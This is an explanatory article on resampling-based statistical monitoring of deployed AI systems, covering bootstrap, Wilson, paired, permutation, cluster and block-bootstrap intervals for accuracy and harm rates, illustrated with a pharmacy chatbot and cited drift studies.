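# Resampling-based monitoring of AI accuracy and of helpful and harmful behaviour

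## What does it mean to monitor an AI system by resampling?

Resampling-based monitoring means checking an AI system repeatedly after its release. The operator takes random samples of what the system does and measures how often its answers are right and how often they help or harm users. The operator then uses statistical methods to assess how reliable those figures are and whether they have changed since the last check. Most of these methods are decades old, but studies that track chatbots over time began to appear in 2023.

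Suppose a chain of pharmacies runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their medicines. In October the assistant holds 240,000 conversations, and the chain stores them all. That is too many to read, so at the end of the month a program picks 1,000 at random. Pharmacists read these and label each one for accuracy, benefit to the customer and harm. They label accuracy and harm separately because a wrong answer can be harmless, such as an incorrect closing time, and a correct one can be dangerous, such as the lethal dose of a drug given to a customer in despair. The pharmacists mark 870 conversations accurate, 610 beneficial and 12 harmful. In November they label a new random sample of 1,000 conversations, and the counts are 830, 600 and 19.

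The harm rate, the share of interactions that a stated procedure labels harmful, has risen from 1.2% to 1.9%. (The benefit rate is the share labelled beneficial.) The rise may reflect which conversations happened to be sampled. The population is all the month's conversations, and the sample is the 1,000 that the pharmacists read. Another random 1,000 would have given a somewhat different count. The gap between the sample's figure and the population's figure is called sampling error. It arises by chance and tends to shrink as the sample grows. A confidence interval indicates how large this error is likely to be. It is a range computed so that, over many repeated samples, it contains the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%.

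If the conversations are independent, the 95% interval for the change in the harm rate runs from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 1.8. Chance alone could easily explain the rise from 12 to 19, but the chain cannot conclude that nothing happened, because the interval includes a rise of 1.8 points, which would more than double the harm rate. The evidence for a change in accuracy is clearer. Accuracy fell by 4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 7, and chance rarely produces a drop that large.

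This method works only if the conversations are drawn at random. If the pharmacists had read only conversations that ended in a complaint, they would have found more harm but learned little about how common it is. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about developers' pre-release tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Prompts picked for their difficulty are good for stress-testing a model, but they give a distorted picture of what users type. Real harm rates can also be far lower than the pharmacy's. These OpenAI researchers used judges, AI models that label another model's responses, and found harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 replies would usually contain one case or none.

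A random sample estimates a propensity, which is how often a system behaves in a given way over a stated set of situations. This is different from what the system is able to do, and the set of situations matters as much as the behaviour.

### Two meanings of resampling

The intervals above come from a textbook formula for proportions. Many quantities have no convenient formula, and for those the usual tool is the bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced and named in *Bootstrap Methods*. The ideal way to learn how much a figure varies by chance would be to draw many fresh samples of 1,000 conversations and label them all. The pharmacy chain cannot afford that, so it uses its one sample in place of the population. A computer draws 1,000 labels at random from the 1,000 it already has, putting each back before the next draw, so some conversations turn up more than once and others not at all.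 It calculates the harm rate in this artificial sample, then repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the spread that fresh samples would have shown. Efron's simplest example was a quantity that is always zero or one, like a harm label, and for that the bootstrap gives the same answer as the textbook formula. Efron also applied it to the median and to the error rate of a classification rule, where it did better than older methods. Redrawing adds no information, so if the original sample contained too many complaints, the artificial samples will have the same bias.

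Efron listed "resampling" among the paper's key words, and statisticians still use the word for this redrawing of stored records. People who work on language models also use it for having a model answer a stored conversation again, which is what Williams and colleagues mean. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the procedure as taking recent conversations, removing the older model's reply, and having a candidate model write a new one.

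Both procedures start from stored conversations but serve different purposes. The pharmacy chain can resample its records to estimate how far October's harm rate could have differed by chance. This produces no new text, so it would work even if the chain had switched the assistant off. The chain can regenerate responses to see what a model would do in those conversations, whether that model is next month's version or the present one on a second attempt. Somebody then has to label the new responses. An analyst can use both procedures, regenerating 1,000 replies with a new model and then bootstrapping the new labels to put an interval around the new harm rate.

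### What can change after release

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, accuracy or behaviour. Its most obvious cause is a new version of the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks. Both models are long out of date, but the comparison remains the standard early example. Some of its results, in per cent:

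| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly told prime from composite numbers | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Answered sensitive questions directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Same code, after removal of surrounding text | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on the first two measures, so "ChatGPT got worse" would be a poor summary. In the prime-number test, half of the 1,000 numbers were prime and half composite. The June version of GPT-4 called almost all of them composite, which gives an accuracy of about 50%. It would have scored nearly 100% on a test of only composite numbers. Its behaviour did change drastically, but the size of the fall in accuracy depends on the test's mix of primes and composites.

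The code results show why propensity and ability need separate measurements. In June GPT-4 began to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running, although the prompt asked for code only. Once the researchers removed the marks, more of the programs passed than in March. GPT-4 had become better at writing correct code but much less likely to deliver it in the requested form, and the change in form mattered more to any company that fed the output straight into other software.

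Language model outputs are partly random, so some answers would have differed between March and June even without an update. Chen and colleagues measured this by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% of opinions changed between March and June, which is good evidence of a real shift. Such checks are rarer than they should be. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews this comparison and several later drift studies, and reports that none gives the smallest change it could have detected.

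Chen and colleagues knew which versions they were comparing, but users often do not. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested how chatbots behave in long conversations with users who may be slipping into delusion. They compared their results from early October 2025 with an existing benchmark's results from mid-August, for models accessed under the same names. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, but GPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. GPT-4o's stable scores make a fault in the procedure less likely, though the comparison rests on only 14 prompts. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT from month to month and found that its scores moved in steps, which suggests unannounced updates with stable periods between them. On a reading-comprehension test, for example, its score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April.

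A system can drift while its model stays the same, because the model is only one of its parts. The operator may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) also lists changes to the documents that a system retrieves, the tools it calls and the policy that governs its refusals. The software around the model can also affect the result. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a question-answering program built on GPT-4 got 1.2% of answers right in March and 37.8% in June, partly because the program could not read the format of the March version's replies and so discarded some correct answers.

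Users also change. New groups arrive, students come back in September, and people learn from earlier replies what to ask for and how to get round a refusal. Facts change too. If a regulator recalls a medicine in November, the answer the pharmacy assistant gave about it in October is no longer correct.

It is hard to say how much each of these contributes. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour across several ChatGPT models and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, though the largest shifts tended to come with new models. They caution that OpenAI was also updating system prompts in the same period, so the variation within a model's service cannot be attributed to its users alone.

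Sometimes the measurement changes. Williams and colleagues had to recompute some of GPT-5's published test results because the judges had changed since the original release. The pharmacy chain has the same problem if a stricter pharmacist joins the panel in November. It can have the November panel relabel a batch of October's conversations and the November assistant answer October's questions again. If accuracy on October's questions is still about 87% under the same labelling rules, a change in the customers' questions is a more likely cause of the fall than a change in the model.

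### Who monitors, and what EU law requires

Developers are best placed to monitor a system, because they hold the logs and know when they changed something. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes using AI judges to search stored ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsens as they talk, in case the model's replies contributed. The search covers only users whose settings allow this use of their data. Deployers, the organisations that put a system to work, see fewer conversations but can more easily learn what happened afterwards. A hospital, for example, can find out whether a patient got better. Outside researchers usually have neither logs nor outcomes. They put a fixed set of questions to the public version of a model and estimate its propensity on those questions, which may differ a good deal from its propensity in ordinary use.

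In the European Union, some of this monitoring is becoming a legal duty. Article 72 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risk. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, explains the duty in a non-binding guide with two worked examples, a system that helps decide staff promotions and a smart insulin pump. The guide envisages indicators with thresholds that trigger automatic alerts. Deployers must tell the provider when a system begins to behave abnormally. Article 72 sets no sample size or statistical method, so a provider could comply with a monthly percentage without a confidence interval.

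The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the deadlines for its high-risk rules, on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and August 2028 for the remaining high-risk systems, which are mainly AI in products already under EU safety law. The monitoring article, Article 72, seems to apply earlier to some of those products. Digital Policy Alert, an online register of digital regulation, lists 2 August 2026 as the date it began to apply to them. Article 72 does not cover a general-purpose chatbot merely because many people use it, and most of the published evidence on drift concerns such chatbots.

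## How does the bootstrap put error bars on accuracy and harm rates?

Putting a bootstrap interval around a monthly percentage takes only a few lines of code. Suppose the pharmacists audit 400 of the assistant's answers and find 352 correct, an accuracy of 88%. The chain's analyst bootstraps the labels as follows:

1. Take the n = 400 labels, each 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.
2. Draw 400 labels from them at random, putting each back before the next draw. This is one resample.
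3. Calculate the accuracy in the resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times, where B is usually 1,000 or more.
5. Sort the B accuracies and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Statisticians call this a percentile interval. With B = 1,000, its ends are roughly the 25th and 975th values in the sorted list. The pharmacy's interval runs from about 84.8% to 91.2%. A typical resample leaves out about 147 of the 400 answers and repeats others, so its accuracy tends to differ from 88% by a point or two. A larger B makes the ends vary less from one run of the program to the next, but it does not narrow the interval, because the width depends on the 400 labels.

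The bootstrap treats the sample as the population, so the analyst knows the true rate, 88%, and can measure how far each resample's rate is from it. If the sample resembles the population, these differences will be spread out much like the unobservable error in the original 88% estimate.

For a simple rate, the error from this substitution is easy to check. If the true accuracy is p, the accuracy of a fresh sample of 400 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/400). The bootstrap in effect uses the observed accuracy, 0.88, in place of p, which gives 1.62 percentage points. If the true accuracy were 86%, the correct figure would be 1.73, so the bootstrap's figure would be only slightly too low.

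All this assumes the records are independent. When they come in clusters, redrawing them one by one can give very inaccurate intervals. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate computers, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 17% of the time.

An interval is most useful when somebody has decided beforehand what accuracy is acceptable. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, tried this on two industrial systems. One estimates the free deck space on oil platforms from photographs and had to be right for at least 70% of images. The other detects credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98% of frauds. The researchers draw 1,000 resamples of the test set, then divide the average minus the required minimum by the average minus the lower end of the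 interval. A ratio below 1 means the interval extends below the minimum. If the pharmacy chain required 85%, its ratio would be 3.0 divided by 3.2, or about 0.94, so the audit's 88% would not be enough to show that the assistant meets the standard.

### Statistics with no simple formula

For plain accuracy, the bootstrap is unnecessary because the textbook formula (1.96 standard deviations either side of 88%) gives the same interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the F1 score as a case where the bootstrap is more useful. F1 is a common measure of how well a program sorts texts into categories.

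Suppose the pharmacy chain tests a filter that flags harmful conversations. Pharmacists have labelled 400 conversations, of which 40 are harmful. The filter flags 44, and 32 of those really are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 32/44, or 73%. Its recall, the share of harmful conversations that it flags, is 32/40, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

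F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 76%

F1 is not a simple proportion, so the textbook formula does not apply. To bootstrap it, the analyst redraws whole conversations, each with the pharmacists' label and the filter's decision, and calculates F1 on every resample. The interval runs from about 65% to 86%. This is wide for a test on 400 conversations because F1 leaves out the 348 harmless ones that the filter rightly ignored and depends only on the other 52. Statisticians can derive an approximate formula for F1, which gives 66% to 86% here, but they would need a new derivation for every new statistic, while the bootstrap only requires changing the line of code that calculates the score.

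### Comparing two versions on the same questions

Now suppose the developer updates the model, and the chain has the new version answer the same 400 questions. This step is regeneration of responses. The pharmacists mark the new answers and compare them with the old ones:

| | New answer correct | New answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old answer correct | 332 | 20 |
| Old answer wrong | 8 | 40 |

Twenty answers got worse and eight got better, so accuracy fell from 88% to 85%, a change of −3 points. To estimate a 95% interval for the change, the analyst resamples the questions, keeping each question's old and new marks together. The interval runs from about −5.6 to −0.4 points. If the analyst instead treats the same 800 marks as two unrelated samples, old and new, the interval runs from about −7.7 to +1.7 points. Only the paired interval excludes zero.

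The reason is that hard questions tend to be hard for both versions. If the 400 questions happen to include more hard ones than usual, both accuracies come out too low, and most of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The unpaired calculation ignores this. It adds the two sampling variances as if each version had been unlucky or lucky separately, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate.) The paired calculation depends on the answers that changed. With b answers worse and c better out of n,

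standard error of the change = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

For b = 20, c = 8 and n = 400, this is 1.3 points. With separate samples, the pharmacists would have to mark about 1,350 answers for each version to get the same precision. The gain is often larger. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for a model with about 50% accuracy when about 10% of the marks change.

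Pairing requires the same questions. The chain cannot pair October's random sample of conversations with November's, because they are different conversations.

Some marks will change between runs even if the model has not changed. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran one model, Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, on 25,282 benchmark questions, then ran it again with the same settings and with different software and hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the marks flipped from right to wrong or back, because tiny rounding errors can change a model's answer. They also tested compressed versions of the model, which are cheaper to run. In one version, 8.7% of the marks flipped, 1,095 for the worse and 1,106 for the better, so accuracy was essentially unchanged. In another, 9.0% flipped, 1,241 for the worse and 1,042 for the better, a loss of 0.8 points that would be very unlikely by chance alone. The total number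 of flips was similar in both versions, so an operator would have to compare the flips in each direction to tell them apart.

Kübler and colleagues conclude from this that questions that never flip add work to a paired test but no evidence of a change. They ran the original model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 questions whose marks never varied. Dropping those would have kept 86% of the flips in one of the compressed versions. Doing the same could nearly halve the pharmacy chain's marking. The chain could still use the remaining questions to detect a change, but not to estimate the assistant's accuracy, because they would no longer be a random sample of what customers ask.

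### Permutation and sign-flip tests

The bootstrap redraws the questions to estimate how much the observed change of −3 points could vary. A permutation test also resamples the records, but it shuffles the labels "old" and "new" to work out how often chance would produce a change this large if the update made no difference.

For paired answers, the shuffling means randomly flipping signs. The analyst scores each question −1 if the answer got worse, +1 if it got better and 0 if the mark stayed the same. If the two versions are equally good, an answer that got worse could just as easily have got better. The computer simulates a coin toss for each question, reverses the sign of the score if the coin comes up heads, and adds up the scores. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of totals to expect if the versions are equally good.

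The zeros stay zero however the coin lands, so only the 28 flipped answers matter, and the p-value can be calculated exactly. If nothing had changed, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would come up about 3.6% of the time, and this probability is the p-value. It agrees with the paired interval, which only just excludes zero. This calculation is the exact version of McNemar's test, which dates from a 1947 paper. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided form that counts only splits in the direction of harm, which would halve the pharmacy's p-value to 1.8%. The one-sided form is reasonable only if the operator decided before seeing the marks to look only for deterioration.

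Kübler and colleagues found that a permutation test gives almost the same p-values as McNemar's test on right-or-wrong marks. They recommend the permutation test for graded scores, such as ratings of a summary, because reducing these to right or wrong loses information. They also report that their tests can detect a drop as small as 0.3 points. They found this drop in a compressed version of a larger model on 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 2.5%. The evidence is weaker than that p-value would usually provide, because they flag a model if any of three related tests gives a p-value below 5%, and they tried the tests on many versions.

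A permutation test also works on separate samples, such as October's and November's, which had 12 and 19 harmful conversations. The computer pools all 2,000 labels, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of 1,000 and records the difference in harmful cases. The groups differ by seven or more in about 28% of shuffles. This is the chance of seeing a difference that large if nothing changed between the months, not the chance that nothing changed.

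### Why small samples cause trouble

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and researchers can check this by simulation, where they choose the true value.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated small evaluations of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook formula for large samples.) They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each one, they generated 200 artificial sets of marks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. They calculated every kind of interval for each set, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap, and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy.

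Both the textbook intervals and the bootstrap intervals were too narrow. The bootstrap did poorly for single accuracies, paired comparisons between models and F1. Even with 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals missed the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That figure is an average over all possible accuracies, and the intervals did much worse for systems that are nearly always right. Bowyer and colleagues call the failure "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for the average shortfall of 2.5 points but less so for those systems.

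In Anglin's simulations with a true rate of 95%, the percentile bootstrap interval contained the true rate 66% of the time with 20 records and 38% of the time with 10. Most of the misses come from samples without errors. A system that is right 95% of the time will get 20 questions out of 20 right in 36% of samples. The bootstrap only redraws records from the sample, so every resample of a perfect sample is also perfect, and the interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem in real results from a mathematics contest with 15 questions.

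Harm rates have the same problem, because a harm rate of 5% is mathematically equivalent to an accuracy of 95%. Anglin found that when the percentile interval missed a high success rate, the whole interval usually lay above it, which made the system look better than it was. An interval that missed a low harm rate would usually lie below it, and a sample with no harmful events would give an interval from zero to zero. In both cases the operator is likely to be too confident that the system is safe. The same caution applies to the fraud detector that had to catch 98% of frauds, because at such a high rate the plain bootstrap needs many known frauds before the operator can trust the lower end of its interval.

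### Better intervals for small samples

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, contains every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably unsurprising. The textbook formula uses the observed rate to calculate the spread. Wilson's method uses each candidate rate in turn, so the interval does not collapse when the sample is perfect. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its centre is

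(number of successes + z²/2) / (n + z²)

which is nearly what the analyst would get by adding two successes and two failures to the data. The other alternative is Bayesian. The analyst begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, updates this with the data, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. Strictly, such a range is a credible interval and has a different meaning, but it came close to 95% coverage in the simulations at every sample size, as the Wilson interval did.

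Neither the Wilson interval nor this simple Bayesian one applies directly to F1. Bowyer and colleagues extend the Bayesian method to cover it, while Anglin corrects the bootstrap by adding invented records, called pseudo-counts. For a single rate, the analyst adds one success and one failure, then bootstraps the n + 2 records as usual. For F1, the analyst adds one record of each possible kind: a harmful conversation that the filter flagged, a harmful one that it missed, a harmless one that it flagged, and a harmless one that it let through. The invented records change the result considerably in a sample of 20 but hardly at all in a sample of 1,000.

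Approximate 95% intervals for three of the pharmacy's possible results, in per cent:

| Result | Plain bootstrap | Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 352 of 400 answers correct | 84.8 to 91.2 | 84.6 to 90.9 | 84.4 to 90.8 |
| 12 of 1,000 conversations harmful | 0.6 to 1.9 | 0.6 to 2.0 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| 20 of 20 answers correct | 100 to 100 | 86 to 100 | 84 to 100 |

Anglin simulated single rates with samples of 10 to 250 records and true rates from 50% to 95%, and pseudo-counts kept the coverage at about 95% or higher. Adding two successes and two failures before bootstrapping was too much, and placed the intervals too low for very accurate systems. Anglin also simulated F1 for a category that makes up 10% of the records. The plain bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 records, and was often still below 95% with 100 to 300. With pseudo-counts, coverage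 was almost always about right.

An older fix is the BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") bootstrap, which shifts the cut-off points to allow for a lopsided distribution of resamples. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that offers it alongside percentile and Wilson intervals. Anglin found BCa better than the percentile method but still unreliable for a true rate of 90% with fewer than 50 records, or 95% with fewer than 75.

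In the most recent simulations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared many methods on artificial data and on real benchmark results. It advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 records. On paired right-or-wrong marks, none of the bootstrap methods tested reached 95% coverage, even at 100 records. On graded scores, a variant that adds a little random noise to each resample did reach 95%, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew. Arawjo does not list a variant with pseudo-counts, so these results do not contradict Anglin's.

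For paired comparisons, Arawjo also disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues, who recommend a Bayesian method. Arawjo found that a formula by Bonett and Price (2012) had better coverage in the worst cases and produced fewer false alarms. The formula works much like pseudo-counts. The analyst adds one answer that got worse and one that got better, then applies the ordinary paired formula. For the pharmacy's update, this gives an interval of −5.6 to −0.3 points, almost the same as before. Anglin tested pseudo-counts on single rates and F1 but not on paired differences, so the Bonett–Price formula is the safer choice for paired differences.

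Bowyer and colleagues accept that the textbook formula works well for evaluations with thousands of questions, but they name no sample size at which it becomes safe, because that depends on the case. The plain bootstrap has no fixed threshold either. It is adequate for several hundred independent records when both outcomes are common, as in the audit of 400 answers, where the table's three methods agree to within half a percentage point. The number of records with the rarer outcome is a better guide than the total. October's sample of 1,000 conversations contains only 12 harmful ones, and the plain bootstrap gives an upper limit of 1.9% for the harm rate, compared with 2.1% from Wilson's method. For a single accuracy or harm rate, the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and no worse on large samples, so an operator has little reason to use the bootstrap.

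## What should be resampled when records are not independent?

The Wilson interval and the plain bootstrap both assume that records are independent, but monitoring records often are not. The pharmacy chain's regular customers ask about the same prescriptions repeatedly, so if the assistant gives one of them a wrong answer on Monday, it may well repeat the error on Thursday. The chain therefore learns less from ten conversations with one customer than from one conversation with each of ten customers. A cluster is a group of records that resemble one another, such as one customer's conversations.

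Suppose the pharmacists label 2,000 conversations from 200 users, ten from each, and the marks of any two conversations by the same user have a correlation of r = 0.2. If a single mark has variance σ², the total of m independent marks has variance mσ². When the marks are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of rσ², and the variance becomes mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

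design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. For the pharmacy it gives 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 2,000 conversations carry as much information as about 714 independent ones (2,000/2.8). If the accuracy is 87%, the interval that assumes independence extends 1.5 points either side, but the correct one extends 2.5.

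The plain bootstrap also gives 1.5. It redraws 2,000 conversations one at a time, so nearly every resample contains all 200 users in roughly their original proportions. The resamples therefore leave out how accuracy would vary with a different set of users, and much of the uncertainty comes from that variation.

Labelling more conversations from the same users helps little. If the chain labelled 4,000 conversations from the same 200 users, they would be equivalent to 833 independent ones, and adding more from those users would never raise that figure above 1,000. If the original 2,000 conversations were spread over 400 users instead, they would be equivalent to 1,111 independent ones.

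A tiny correlation can matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two closely ranked models question by question on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.0002, but with about 860 questions per subject, the design effect was 1.19.

### Redrawing whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap redraws users instead of conversations. It picks 200 users at random with replacement and includes all ten conversations from each, twice if a user is picked twice. The rest of the procedure is the same as in the plain bootstrap. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states the rule as "resample the cluster and never the row". The paper could not apply this rule to one set of 670 responses to 52 prompts because only the overall rate had been saved, so it calculated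 a Wilson interval as if there were 52 records. This is safe, but the interval is usually wider than necessary. An operator can avoid the problem by storing a user or question identifier with every label.

Qiu tested how well the cluster bootstrap works on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of school mathematics problems in which many problems are variants of one template. The correlation within templates was about 0.74 for the model tested. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from different numbers of templates and checked the 95% intervals against the score on the whole pool:

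| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in every row, although the real spread more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap did much better, but its coverage was still too low with ten templates because ten clusters are a small sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the cluster bootstrap's coverage for tests of 40 tasks was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and zero with one. With only one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Ignoring the clusters gave 83% coverage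 there, so the cluster bootstrap can be worse than no correction.

Qiu proposes estimating r from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks, even with a single repository. The pharmacy chain could estimate r from October's large sample and apply it to a small one in November. This assumes that r stayed about the same, but Qiu found that r varied about tenfold between the AI systems tested on SWE-bench.

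Having few clusters is a particular problem when harm is rare. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) collected 84 answers to each of 20 test items and resampled whole items. (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also resamples whole questions.) The p-value for one effect on harmful answers was 0.025 with a large-sample formula and 0.18 with the cluster bootstrap. The effect kept its direction in 99.5% of resamples, but in a few resamples the harmful answers hardly varied, which made the standard errors unstable. The researchers kept 0.025 as their main result. Neither p-value looks dependable with only 20 items, and more answers to the same items would not help much.

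A grouping counts as a cluster only if a fresh sample could contain different groups. Qiu shows this by sorting the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. Ordinary intervals had 58% coverage when each simulated test used only 12 of the combinations, and 99% when every test had the same mix. The pharmacy chain therefore does not need to treat its branches as clusters if each branch supplies the same share of the sampled conversations every month.

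### Records that are correlated in time

Records made at about the same time can also resemble each other. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 scores showed no long-term drift, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages. The gap between the highest and lowest points of these rhythms was about 14% of the full scale. They suggest that busy servers may be the cause, but did not test this. Because the study used only one task, it cannot show how common the pattern is. Still, an operator who always tests at the same hour could mistake that hour's score for the model's average.

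In *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, Kunsch (1989) dealt with such data by resampling blocks of consecutive records. Suppose the pharmacy chain has a daily accuracy figure for 91 days and chooses blocks of seven days. There are 85 such blocks, because one can start on any of the first 85 days. The computer draws 13 of them with replacement, joins them into an artificial series of 91 days, calculates the average, and repeats. Each block keeps its days in order, which preserves most of the resemblance between neighbouring days. This method, the moving-block bootstrap, assumes that the process is stationary, meaning that its average and correlations do not change over the period, so it is unsuitable for a period that spans a suspected change.

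The block length is hard to choose. Short blocks break up the dependence and usually make the interval too narrow, while long ones leave too few distinct blocks for a stable result. Nordman and Lahiri (2014), in *Convergence rates of empirical block length selectors for block bootstrap*, give the approximate mean squared error of the bootstrap's variance estimate for n records and blocks of length ℓ:

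error ≈ B²/ℓ² + Vℓ/n

B and V are constants that depend on how the records are correlated. The error is smallest at ℓ = (2B²n/V)^(1/3), so the best length only doubles when there are eight times as many records. The operator does not know B and V, but several methods estimate the best length from the data. Nordman and Lahiri show that one by Politis and White has the fastest-shrinking error when estimating a variance.

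Researchers often choose a block length based on what they know of the data, then vary it to see whether their conclusions change. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors of network attacks, used blocks of 100 records because 90% of attacks lasted 70 records or fewer. Using blocks of 250 changed none of nine conclusions, and using blocks of 2,600, longer than the longest attack, changed one.

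*A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) converts the result into an effective sample size:

effective n = n × (width of the Wilson interval / width of the block interval)²

If the block interval is twice as wide as the ordinary one, for example, the records are equivalent to a quarter as many independent records. Sometimes the correction makes little difference, as in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of language model designs, where block intervals were at most 1.09 times as wide as ordinary ones.

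Resampling blocks can also put records side by side that were far apart in the original data. Bühlmann (2002), in *Bootstraps for Time Series*, warns that this happens wherever two blocks join. It hardly affects an average, but it can badly distort a statistic that compares consecutive records. Bühlmann credits Kunsch with the solution, which is to form the pairs of consecutive records first and then resample blocks of pairs.

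Both this problem and a shortage of blocks seem to affect a study of loan defaults by Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. Their data set contains 1.35 million loans, but they tested their prediction model year by year from 2010 to 2018, which gives only nine blocks. They compared policies for updating the model by their volatility, the average year-to-year change in its ability to rank borrowers plus the change in its calibration error. (Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual default rates.) Results for three of the policies:

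| Policy | Volatility | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.0321 | 0.033 to 0.078 |
| Retrain every year | 0.0309 | 0.028 to 0.066 |
| Update only when monitoring shows a need | 0.0286 | 0.026 to 0.069 |

The intervals overlap too much to tell from nine years of data which policy is steadiest, and Rahman and Tabassum call their bootstrap exploratory. A typical resample contains only about six different years. An interval for the difference between two policies would have been a fairer test, since all the policies were compared over the same years.

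The estimate for the first policy lies outside its interval, probably because resampling single years can put 2010 next to 2017, and non-consecutive years tend to differ more than consecutive ones. Resampling the eight year-to-year changes would avoid this, but eight is also a very small sample.

### Repeating every step that depends on the data

Operators often use the same data to choose a setting and to measure how well it works. The pharmacy chain might set its harm filter's cut-off so that the filter flags at most 10% of harmless conversations. Another sample would have led to a slightly different cut-off. If the chain keeps the original cut-off in every resample, its interval leaves out this variation. The chain must therefore choose the cut-off again in each resample, and repeat any other step that depends on the data, such as removing outliers.

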